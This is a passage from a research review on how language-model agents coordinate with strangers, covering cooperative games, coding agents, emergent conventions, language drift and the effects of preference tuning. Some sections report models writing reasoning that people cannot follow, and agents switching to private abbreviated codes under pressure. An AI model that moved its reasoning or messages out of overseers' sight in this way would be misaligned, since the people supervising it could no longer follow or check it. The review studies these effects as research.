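| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot, but even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 had. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more effort lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, apparently because it more often concluded that its partner would use the same code. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that many larger models missed.

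### Written coordination principles

If models can't work out what to do from their shared background, their developers could agree on some instructions. Hayler and colleagues wrote a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that every agent receives and that doesn't mention any particular game. The instruction is to avoid any action that depends on a signalling code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed.

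With this text in the prompt, four models from different developers removed the barrier in every pairing and always scored 5. Examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well. Code agents, too, went from an average of −0.51 with other models to 4.46. The results for text agents playing with copies of themselves were more mixed:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without and with principles | GPT-5.2, without and with principles |
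|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | −0.75, 5.00 | 4.50, 5.00 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 95.80, 50.00 | 82.71, 50.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38, 8.22 | 8.92, 7.64 |

The second game is a ten-round version of cat-and-dog, in which players can settle on a code early and use it for the remaining rounds. Agents with the principles never settled on one. They gave up points for the safe option every time, and their scores fell by almost half. Off-belief learning has the same weakness. In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and agents with the principles sometimes each waited for the other to go first.

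The researchers also had a language model improve the text by testing variants on two games. The resulting version asks for actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about a third as long as the original and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast and modestly better for other models.

The principles work by steering agents away from signals whose meaning they don't share. The principles' success is therefore evidence that the models can follow a common instruction and that they lacked a common code. Developers would also have to adopt the same written principles in advance, much as they would have to agree on Other-Play.

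### Coding agents in larger games

Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models in larger games. Their coding agents could write a program, test it against itself and revise it for up to two hours. They had no internet access, could not read the game's source code and never saw another agent's program. Each model had six runs, each starting from a differently worded prompt.

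The table gives average scores between separate runs. The first column of figures shows the best result among the learning methods that Chirra and colleagues compared, none of which used a language model.

| Game | Best other method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, demonstration (simple) | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, demonstration (wide) | 62 | 211 | 203 |
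| Overcooked V2, grounded (simple) | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, grounded (ring) | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Overcooked V2, test-time (simple) | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked V2, test-time (wide) | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the version of Yokai with imperfect memory, the two coding agents scored higher than pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 over a small sample of 25 games. Programs written by different models also worked together. In the Overcooked V2 and Yokai games tested, they scored higher than the best of the other methods, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the strongest pair.

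In Overcooked V2, only some of the cooks know which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The three kinds of layout give a cook different ways to learn the recipe without a code agreed in advance. In the grounded layouts, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but loses 5 points. In the demonstration layouts, a cook can watch which ingredients a partner puts in the shared pot. In the test-time layouts, the players can try out a signal, see whether the delivery was correct, and change how they interpret the signal if it wasn't.

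### Why the results differ

The grounded layouts pose nearly the same choice as the cat-and-dog game, between giving up 5 points for a fact and relying on a signal that a stranger may misread. As a text agent, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up points for the fact in at most 11% of cat-and-dog games. As a coding agent, it scored 129 and 133 across runs in the two grounded layouts, well above the other methods. Because both studies tested this model, a newer model can't be the whole explanation for the different results.

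Repeated testing is not always necessary either. Chirra and colleagues compared full two-hour runs with programs written by a model in a single attempt, as in the earlier study. Refinement raised the score across runs in 25 of 30 comparisons, and GPT-6 Astra's score in nine-card Yokai rose from 5.7 to 7.3 with its help. But in the simple grounded layout, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 130 in a single attempt and 129 after refinement, while GPT-6 Astra went from 132 to 137. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna did need the testing, which raised its score in that layout from 3 to 82.

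The games themselves probably account for part of the difference. A correct delivery in Overcooked V2 earns four times the penalty for pressing the button. In the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier costs half the prize, and the models often showed a strong aversion to that cost in their reasoning. Overcooked also gives players time to notice and repair a misunderstanding, whereas Bob gets only one guess in the cat-and-dog game.

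The instructions differed too. Both studies asked for policies that would work with independently developed partners, but Chirra and colleagues also told their agents to avoid private conventions and not to assume that a partner would use the same strategy, roles or communication conventions. These warnings closely resemble the written principles that solved the cat-and-dog game in the other study. Nobody has yet tested the coding agents with the same objective but without these warnings.

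In the closest experiment, Chirra and colleagues kept the models, tools and time limit the same but changed the objective, asking the models to maximize their score with themselves. More capable models then scored higher with themselves, but the gap between those scores and their scores across runs was also larger. Pretraining was the same under both objectives, so it did not by itself keep the models from developing private conventions. Under the original objective, more capable models did better across runs. Capability thus improves coordination when the task calls for it, and otherwise makes a model better at exploiting private conventions.

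It is harder to determine how much pretraining contributes. The models' training data might have included descriptions of these games, so Chirra and colleagues tested their knowledge of them. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six Overcooked V2 layouts. GPT-6 Astra could not name any or explain their coordination problems, yet its programs did about as well. Coding agents also did well in two newly designed layouts, scoring between 45 and 77 across runs, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. Memorized solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation. But a model with no knowledge of a layout may still have learned from human text that people watch what a cook puts in the pot, or that one person should step aside in a narrow corridor. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate this kind of knowledge.

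The most plausible account is that the instruction makes the models look for actions a stranger would understand, and that reasoning and testing help them find and carry out those actions. Pretraining probably helps them judge what a stranger would understand, but no experiment has varied pretraining while holding the other factors fixed.

### Knowing a convention and following it

Hanabi is a more direct test of pretraining because its players have published their conventions. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to explain 12 beginner rules of the H-Group system, and the models earned between 83% and 89% of the available points. The first two premises therefore hold for these conventions, since people wrote them down and models learned them.

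On examples that required applying the rules rather than just knowing them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42%, Claude Fable 5.1 69% and GPT-6 Astra 75%. The table shows how the resulting programs played, with and without the H-Group documentation in the agent's workspace. Their partners were either bots trained on human games or the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows H-Group rules.

| Agent | With itself | Across runs | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
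|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no documentation | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no documentation | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, documentation | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no documentation | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
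| GPT-6 Astra, documentation | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Without the documentation, Fable's programs scored almost ten points more with the Will-Hanabi bot than off-belief learning did. This is the best evidence here that pretraining helps a model play with a partner who follows human conventions, although more cautious play could explain some of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol could recall almost as many rules as Fable but scored half as much with the bot.

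The documentation then added five to eleven points, even though the models already knew most of its contents. For example, in a three-player move called a finesse, one player hints at a card that is one step too high to play, and the next player infers that they must hold the missing card and plays it. GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of possible cases without the documentation and 43% with it. A model that knows a convention may have no reason to think that an unknown partner follows it. The documentation supplies that reason, and the agents also knew that their partners had received the same text.

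The programs follow conventions well but are weaker players than trained neural networks, perhaps because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game has revealed. Chirra and colleagues therefore used the programs to guide self-play. They trained a network with a high entropy bonus and added the penalty

−λ ln π(*a*\*), with λ = 0.2,

where *a*\* is the action the program would take in the network's position and π(*a*\*) is the probability the network gives it. If the program always chooses a single action, this equals KL(τ ‖ π) with the program as the anchor policy τ. The method is thus human-regularized self-play with written rules in place of a clone. instructRL had built an anchor from an instruction in a similar way, but its rules were much simpler.

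The combination did better than either part. With the human-trained bots, self-play alone scored 11.64, GPT-6 Astra's program 17.87, and the guided network 21.75. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the guided network scored higher than the 21.05 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. The guided network had the best results in the comparison with both kinds of partner. The best agent in Dizdarević and colleagues' tests scored 22.59, but off-belief learning also scored higher there, so the figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. The guided network used a convention that people had written down, but no human games.

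### Conventions that emerge among models

Models can also develop conventions by interacting, regardless of what they learned in pretraining. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a group.

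Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two Llama 3 models all agreed on a letter by about the 15th round, while groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Reaching agreement doesn't require knowledge of human conventions, since a simple mathematical model of agents that remember successful choices produces much the same curve of agreement over the rounds.

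Each model favored certain letters, and the favorites differed between models, so the winning letter was not purely a matter of chance. Some of these preferences appeared only through interaction. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose each about half the time at first. But an agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction the agents favored M overall, and successes with M then reinforced the preference. Ashery and colleagues report similar results in models without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is not needed to produce such a bias.

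The preferences also affect how stable a convention is. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the group. The threshold ranged from 2% for one model's weaker letter to 67% for another model's stronger one, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter even without added agents. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

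None of these groups mixed different models. Agents that can interact repeatedly may well overcome their different preferences, but two groups that have each settled on a letter would start out with different conventions, like separate self-play runs.

### Which conventions are shared?

Word meanings are the clearest case of a shared convention. Hayler and colleagues tested this convention with Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in their partner's. People usually show the card most similar to the target. When nothing is similar, the partner can rule out cards that another hint would have suited better. Text agents from four developers matched human performance and mostly used the same strategies. Code agents did poorly because they relied on alphabetical order or card positions instead of the words' meanings.

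Language models also share some arbitrary signals. In a modified version of a game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal it with the actions A and C. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all paired A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels would have scored 8 by playing safe. But in the original game, only the opposite pairing earns the full 10 points. Some programs chose it while others kept the alphabetical pairing, and the average between models fell to 6.48.

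These signals differ from the light in the cat-and-dog game because text pairs A with 1 far more consistently than it pairs "on" with either animal. Models from different developers tend to find the same association when one dominates, but when there are two, as with the order of "on" and "off", they may choose differently and each describe its choice as natural. They can also choose differently when a label competes with a payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lever with a big red arrow over one worth slightly more in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff.

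The first premise is therefore true of word meanings and documented systems such as the H-Group's, but less so of local habits such as what people in Nottingham expect each other to choose. The second premise holds for much of what people have written down, although models don't always act on what they know. The third holds for word meanings and some salient options, but fails for most arbitrary signals. It can hold only partly for technical conventions. In a small version of Hanabi, text agents often failed because the player receiving a hint assumed a well-known human rule, that every hinted card will eventually be played, while the player giving the hint did not follow it.

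## Does fine-tuning erode these conventions or keep them?

Conventions learned in pretraining help a language model coordinate only if they survive fine-tuning, and two kinds of fine-tuning could erode them. Rewarding agents for succeeding at a task together gives them no reason to prefer English to a private code, and DNVI's drift in Diplomacy shows that starting from a human policy may not keep agents using human conventions. Preference tuning, which usually involves no second agent, favors single replies that raters like, and those replies may skip things people normally do in conversation.

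### Negotiators that drifted from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. A network first learned to imitate people from 5,808 written negotiations. It then negotiated with a partner, and its reward was the value of the items it won. When both partners learned, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept the partner fixed as a model that imitated the human negotiators, and followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human conversations.

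The resulting agent still adapted more to its training partner, the clone, than to people. With the clone, it averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an agent that only imitated people. With real people, it averaged 4.3 and the imitator averaged 4.7. Its deals were slightly better than the imitator's, but it reached a deal in only 67% of conversations, compared with 77% for the imitator.

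*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms of drift. Agents may drop grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". They may change what words mean, as when they use "an old teaching" to mean an old man. They may also act differently from what they say, as when an agent agrees to one trade and makes another.

Lu and colleagues studied drift in a translation game. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the agents can turn the English into a code. Seeded iterated learning repeats three steps to prevent this:

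1. The training program copies the current agents, called students, and briefly trains the copies on the reward. These copies are the teachers.
2. The English-writing teacher translates many captions, and the English-writing student imitates the translations for a limited number of updates.
3. The German-writing student practices with the new English-writing student, which stays fixed. The next round starts from these two students.

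A student with limited time learns the regular parts of its teacher's English more easily than the irregular ones. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. The table uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| Training | German (the task) | English (the message) |
|---|---|---|
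| Before practice together | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Reward only | 27.0 | 19.2 |
| Reward only, English-writing agent frozen | 21.0 | 29.4 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | about 29 |

Limiting the length of the English messages only slowed the drift. Imitating human translations throughout training stopped it if the imitation had enough weight, but at the highest weight tested, the German score was 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. The pressure to drift remained under seeded iterated learning too. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and continued with the reward alone, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) later combined the method with imitation of human text, because imitation without seeded iterated learning could collapse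 late in training, while seeded iterated learning alone left agents worse at predicting human text.

### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning less readable?

Current language models have learned from far more human text than those translators did, but their training can create a similar pressure. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the reward often depends only on whether the answer is correct. Like Kate's tipped pill bottle, the chain of thought is a signal that works even if nobody else understands it.

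*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several reports of unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and penalizing this made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. Jose (2025) found illegible passages in the reasoning of leading models. Removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse, so the models apparently used text that people could not follow.

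Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(P ‖ π) averaged over prompts, where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers and π is the model's. They prove that drift has no upper limit under reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, since the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't lower the reward. Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a limit because the training pulls the model toward a fixed set of examples. That limit may be high, and in a given case supervised fine-tuning may cause more drift than reinforcement learning.

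Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps a model's expected reward. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance. To earn the highest reward, a model must always give the best answer, but people sometimes give others. By the paper's definition of drift, a model that reasoned in plain English and was always right would therefore be infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reasons as people do and still answers correctly must be using words differently. But the model could instead use the rare correct human arguments more often, without changing what the words mean.

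Their experiment measures readability more directly. They trained three small base models on grade-school math problems, running reinforcement learning five times and supervised fine-tuning five times on each. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, and three other models tried to guess the answer from the part they saw, without seeing the question. In a second test, the other runs of the same model and training method did the guessing. Negative values in the last two columns mean the reasoning was less readable after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

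| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Readability to other models | Readability to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to read, and models from separate runs had more trouble reading one another's, much as separate self-play runs develop different codes. Qwen, which didn't drift, could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behavior. This is plausible, but it rests on only three models, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The supervised runs learned from human-written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their reasoning was easier to follow.

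### Agents that leave English without any training

Models can also abandon English while their weights stay the same. In Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues' *GlossoGen* (2026), one agent observes a sick alien and another knows the cures, so they have to exchange messages. Each character in a message uses up time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each played 15-round games with a budget of either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. In half of the games, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up time.

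The agents kept to English with the large budget, succeeding in 92% of rounds, but invented codes when they had the small budget and time to confer. The instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left, became "@L12gA" in one run and "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" in another. Perplexity under GPT-2, which measures how badly that model predicts a text, rose from about 320 in the easiest condition to 1,700. Abbreviations also raise perplexity, but the agents could encode and decode combinations they had never used, so they had developed rules and not just shorter spellings. Codes differed between runs of the same model.

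Two weaker open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, stayed with English even when it made them fail, so keeping to English is not always a sign of good coordination. The stronger models had not lost English. They used it when its drawbacks were small enough and replaced it otherwise, which suggests that a model can retain its knowledge of a pretrained convention but stop using it under pressure.

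Training on a group's reward can change behavior in coordination games that are not part of the training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective objective and tested during training in a stag hunt, where hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting alone guarantees a smaller one. The share of agents choosing the stag fell steadily after training step 100. The share whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 on. In a shared-fund game without punishment, agents contributed an average of 81% of their endowment at step 100 and 31% at step 150. Contributions then recovered to about half. The results don't include human players, so they don't show whether the model's behavior became less human.

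### Preference tuning and common-ground acts

People constantly check that they understand each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured three such common-ground acts. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, such as when a student describes being the leader of a class and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding without adding anything.

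The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gives emotional support, teaches English or asks for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave a language model the original conversation up to that point and asked it to write the next message. GPT-4 labeled the acts in both the human's and the model's messages, with an average F1 score of 0.89 against the researchers' own labels. The table shows the percentage of messages containing each act.

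| Setting | Act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| | acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| | clarifying question | 3.1 | 0 |
| Teaching | follow-up question | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| | acknowledgement | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| | clarifying question | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | follow-up question | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| | acknowledgement | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| | clarifying question | 0.3 | 0 |

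Shaikh and colleagues report an average shortfall of 77.5%, though the nine comparisons in the table average about 73%. The shortfall is large in every comparison except the one for a teacher's follow-up questions.

Frequency alone is a poor measure, because a model that asked a question in every message would be irritating. The researchers therefore also measured whether the model used an act at the same points as the human did. Cohen's kappa corrects this agreement for chance:

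κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In emotional support conversations, the rates in the table mean that a human and the model would agree by chance about 67% of the time on whether to ask a follow-up question, mostly because neither asks one. GPT-3.5's kappa was 0.12, which corresponds to 71% agreement. Two people responding to the same conversations reached an average kappa of about 0.38, so even people often disagree about when to ask.

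Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral to find out which part of training was responsible, and tested it on the emotional support conversations. They first used supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and tested ten versions saved during training. Agreement with people showed no detectable trend. They then took the version that agreed best with people and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Agreement fell over ten further versions, and its correlation with the number of training steps averaged −0.79 (−0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions).

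These correlations show how consistently agreement fell, not how far. The figures for the two stages are closer than one might expect:

| Act | Frequency, supervised | Frequency, DPO | Kappa, supervised | Kappa, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty of each kappa is larger than the difference between the two stages. Mistral also used two of the three acts more often after DPO, and it used acknowledgements more often than people do, so the loss was partly in timing. Some initial decline was likely by chance because the starting point was the best of ten noisy versions, but that wouldn't explain a decline that continued throughout DPO.

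A second test used Llama 7B models from the Archangel collection, which other researchers had tuned on human preferences. Agreement with people fell by 39.0% after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and by 42.5% after DPO. The frequency of the acts fell much less, by 7.0% and 12.1%. These changes were in the same direction as those in the first test, which used a different model and different data.

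The preference data may explain the decline. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) mentions a related explanation, that a label on a single reply can't reflect the better answer a question makes possible later. A rater who sees only one reply may reasonably prefer an immediate answer, even if asking first would have saved time.

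The study gives weaker evidence on whether tuning destroyed something that pretraining had provided. It found no trend during supervised fine-tuning, but all ten versions had received some of that training, and agreement was already low. Showing that the pretrained model had these conventions and lost them would also require testing it before any tuning. Prompting GPT-3.5 to use the acts raised the share of messages with follow-up questions from 10.8% to 42.3%, more than people ask, but agreement improved only modestly. The model could produce the acts when told to, but its timing still matched people's poorly.

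### Evidence from real chats

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, later used a language model to label the messages in two large sets of logs from deployed chatbots. Users asked clarifying questions in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. Users also sent almost 16 times as many follow-up requests as the chatbots did. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots instead answered more than the user had requested.

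The figures for clarifying questions compare people seeking help with machines giving it, so the difference could come from their roles. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked clarifying questions in only 2% of turns. The shortage of follow-ups is harder to attribute to roles, since users followed up only 1.7 times as often as the human assistant did. Users also corrected misunderstandings in 18% of turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with the human assistant, though the tasks were different.

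The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real requests, some needing a clarifying or follow-up question and others only an answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged 23% correct, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models almost always answered directly, so they gave the desired response to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others. The answer key comes from a program that predicts how users will react from their first message, and its accuracy was modest (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). Selecting its most confident correct predictions helps, but some requests may still have the wrong label.

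RIFTS confirms that deployed models rarely ask clarifying questions, but it includes no untuned models, so it can't identify the cause. Its newest model dates from early 2025, but *CLAIM* (2026) still describes a consistent gap, in several benchmarks, between answering well and obtaining missing information. But asking more questions is not always better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that answering a model's questions may make users feel understood and less inclined to check its answer, even if it contains errors.

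### Which models predict people better?

Comparing the same model before and after tuning shows more directly what tuning changes. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair had a base model and a tuned version, which had usually gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They described a game and its history to both models and recorded the probability each gave to the choices available to a human player. They then measured how well those probabilities correlated with 10,050 real decisions.

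| Setting | Base model predicts better | Tuned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may mislead | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two players and two actions | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the first four rows, where the games last several rounds, the base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. They still won about five times as often as the tuned models when both received the same format, whether plain text or chat, so the format doesn't explain the result. The comparisons are not fully independent, because all the models predicted the same human decisions, but the ratio is large and holds in every family of games. In bargaining, the base models' advantage was greater among larger models.

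Tuned models did better when players had no history together. In the first round of bargaining, they won 61 comparisons and the base models won 32. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a difference between what people approve of and what they do. Raters reward fair and sensible behavior, which is a good guide to how people play a simple game once. In longer games, people retaliate, build reputations and respond to what happened before, and preference tuning lowers the probability that models give to such behavior.

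This pattern matters for coordination because partners in zero-shot coordination are, by definition, meeting for the first time. The one-shot games included several coordination games, and in stag hunts the tuned models won 60 comparisons to 11. Tuning may therefore help a model predict a new partner's first move but make it worse at predicting a partner it has already played with. However, a model can predict what a person will probably do without choosing the best response. Also, the people in the repeated games were playing against language models, often without knowing it.

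Other comparisons support the result for longer interactions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted human behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The standardized differences were small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Across generations of Alibaba's Qwen, base models became better at predicting people, but the loss from tuning also grew. Tuned models are more deterministic, which makes their predictions worse when human choices vary. The paper argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only became more certain would still pick people's most common choice at least as often as its base model does.

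### Why pretrained conventions may survive

Researchers have three reasons to expect fine-tuning to leave much of what a model learned in pretraining intact. Reinforcement learning can find solutions close to the starting model, tuned models seem to reuse abilities they already had, and some changes in behavior affect only which of its learned habits a model displays.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used only a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. At the same level of success on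 the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better. The difference was greatest in math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of other abilities.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the tuned model π, averaged over prompts from the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own answers. Training makes the successful answers more probable, so it tends to settle on a solution that was already fairly likely under the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward whatever solution the examples contain.

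Their simplest experiment resembles a choice between conventions. A small network was trained to label handwritten digits as odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind, so both "2" and "8" were correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised examples imposed an arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while reinforcement learning let the network settle on any of them. The network forgot less of another task, recognizing clothes, when it could stay near its earlier preferences. Here the divergence from those preferences explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers built supervised examples with the smallest possible divergence, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on the solution a model learns rather than on the training algorithm.

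This also reconciles the result with Sullivan and Koller's. Their supervised examples were human-written solutions, which pulled the models toward readable reasoning. If the examples had come from a model whose reasoning was unreadable, supervised fine-tuning would presumably have taught that style.

Tuning can erase a convention even when the average divergence is small. Suppose a convention matters in one response out of a hundred, and tuning cuts the model's chance of following it from 90% to 10%. The divergence in that response is 1.76, but this adds only about 0.018 to the average. Benchmarks of general knowledge could miss the change altogether. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a single model by rewarding correct answers, so it had no partner to develop a code with. They started from a Qwen model that had already gone through instruction tuning, so their results don't show what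 that earlier tuning had removed.

Two studies offer some further support. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examined how tuning teaches models to rely on a supplied passage (another sense of "grounding"). DPO greatly improved this ability, but in three separate runs, seven of the eight most influential attention heads (components that move information between words) were also among the top eight in the starting model. Tuning had apparently strengthened existing components instead of building new ones. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning reinforced patterns that fit a model's earlier distribution, while the model failed to absorb patterns outside it.

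Shapira and colleagues similarly infer from their games that tuning changes which patterns a model expresses but leaves its knowledge in place. If tuning had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse everywhere, but they predicted one-shot games and lotteries better. The inference is reasonable, though a model could gain knowledge about simple games while losing some about longer ones. For a human partner, the difference between lost and unexpressed knowledge may not matter much, since a model that never asks clarifying questions is no easier to talk to if it has learned when people ask them.

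### Narrower choices can help or hurt

If tuning selects among pretrained habits, it may make models more predictable, and predictable agents are easier to coordinate with. Several studies find that tuned models give less varied answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models give less diverse answers than smaller ones after tuning but not before, and that diversity falls further with more tuning examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety both within and across prompts, and that sampling more randomly can't restore the lost variety. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, some prompts led even base models to converge on the answers that tuned models tend to give, so tuning may expose a tendency already present in the base models.

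A game with two options shows when this is useful. Players earn a point if they choose the same option. Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a base model has learned the same frequencies.

| Model's choices | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Base: A 60%, B 40% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Tuned toward A: A 90%, B 10% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Tuned toward B: A 10%, B 90% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

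Tuning the model toward either option makes it coordinate better with copies of itself, but it coordinates better with people only if the tuning favors the option they usually choose. A small difference in reward is enough to favor the other option. With the penalized objective used in training on human feedback and a penalty weight β of 0.1, tuning would produce the last row if the reward model scored B only 0.26 higher than A.

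The focal-point experiments with Llama and Qwen are consistent with this, since models from one family often agreed with each other on options that people did not favor. However, the experiments didn't compare base and tuned versions, so tuning may not be the reason. If two developers' raters have different tastes, tuning could also push their models toward different options, which would improve coordination within each family and worsen it between families.

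In some games, it is best to be unpredictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an adversary. Base models did best overall because the tuned models were more deterministic and easier to exploit. The same determinism would help two copies of a model pick the same hiding place, so whether it is a defect depends on whether the other player is an opponent or a partner, and on whether a partner has similar habits.

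### Safety data in particular

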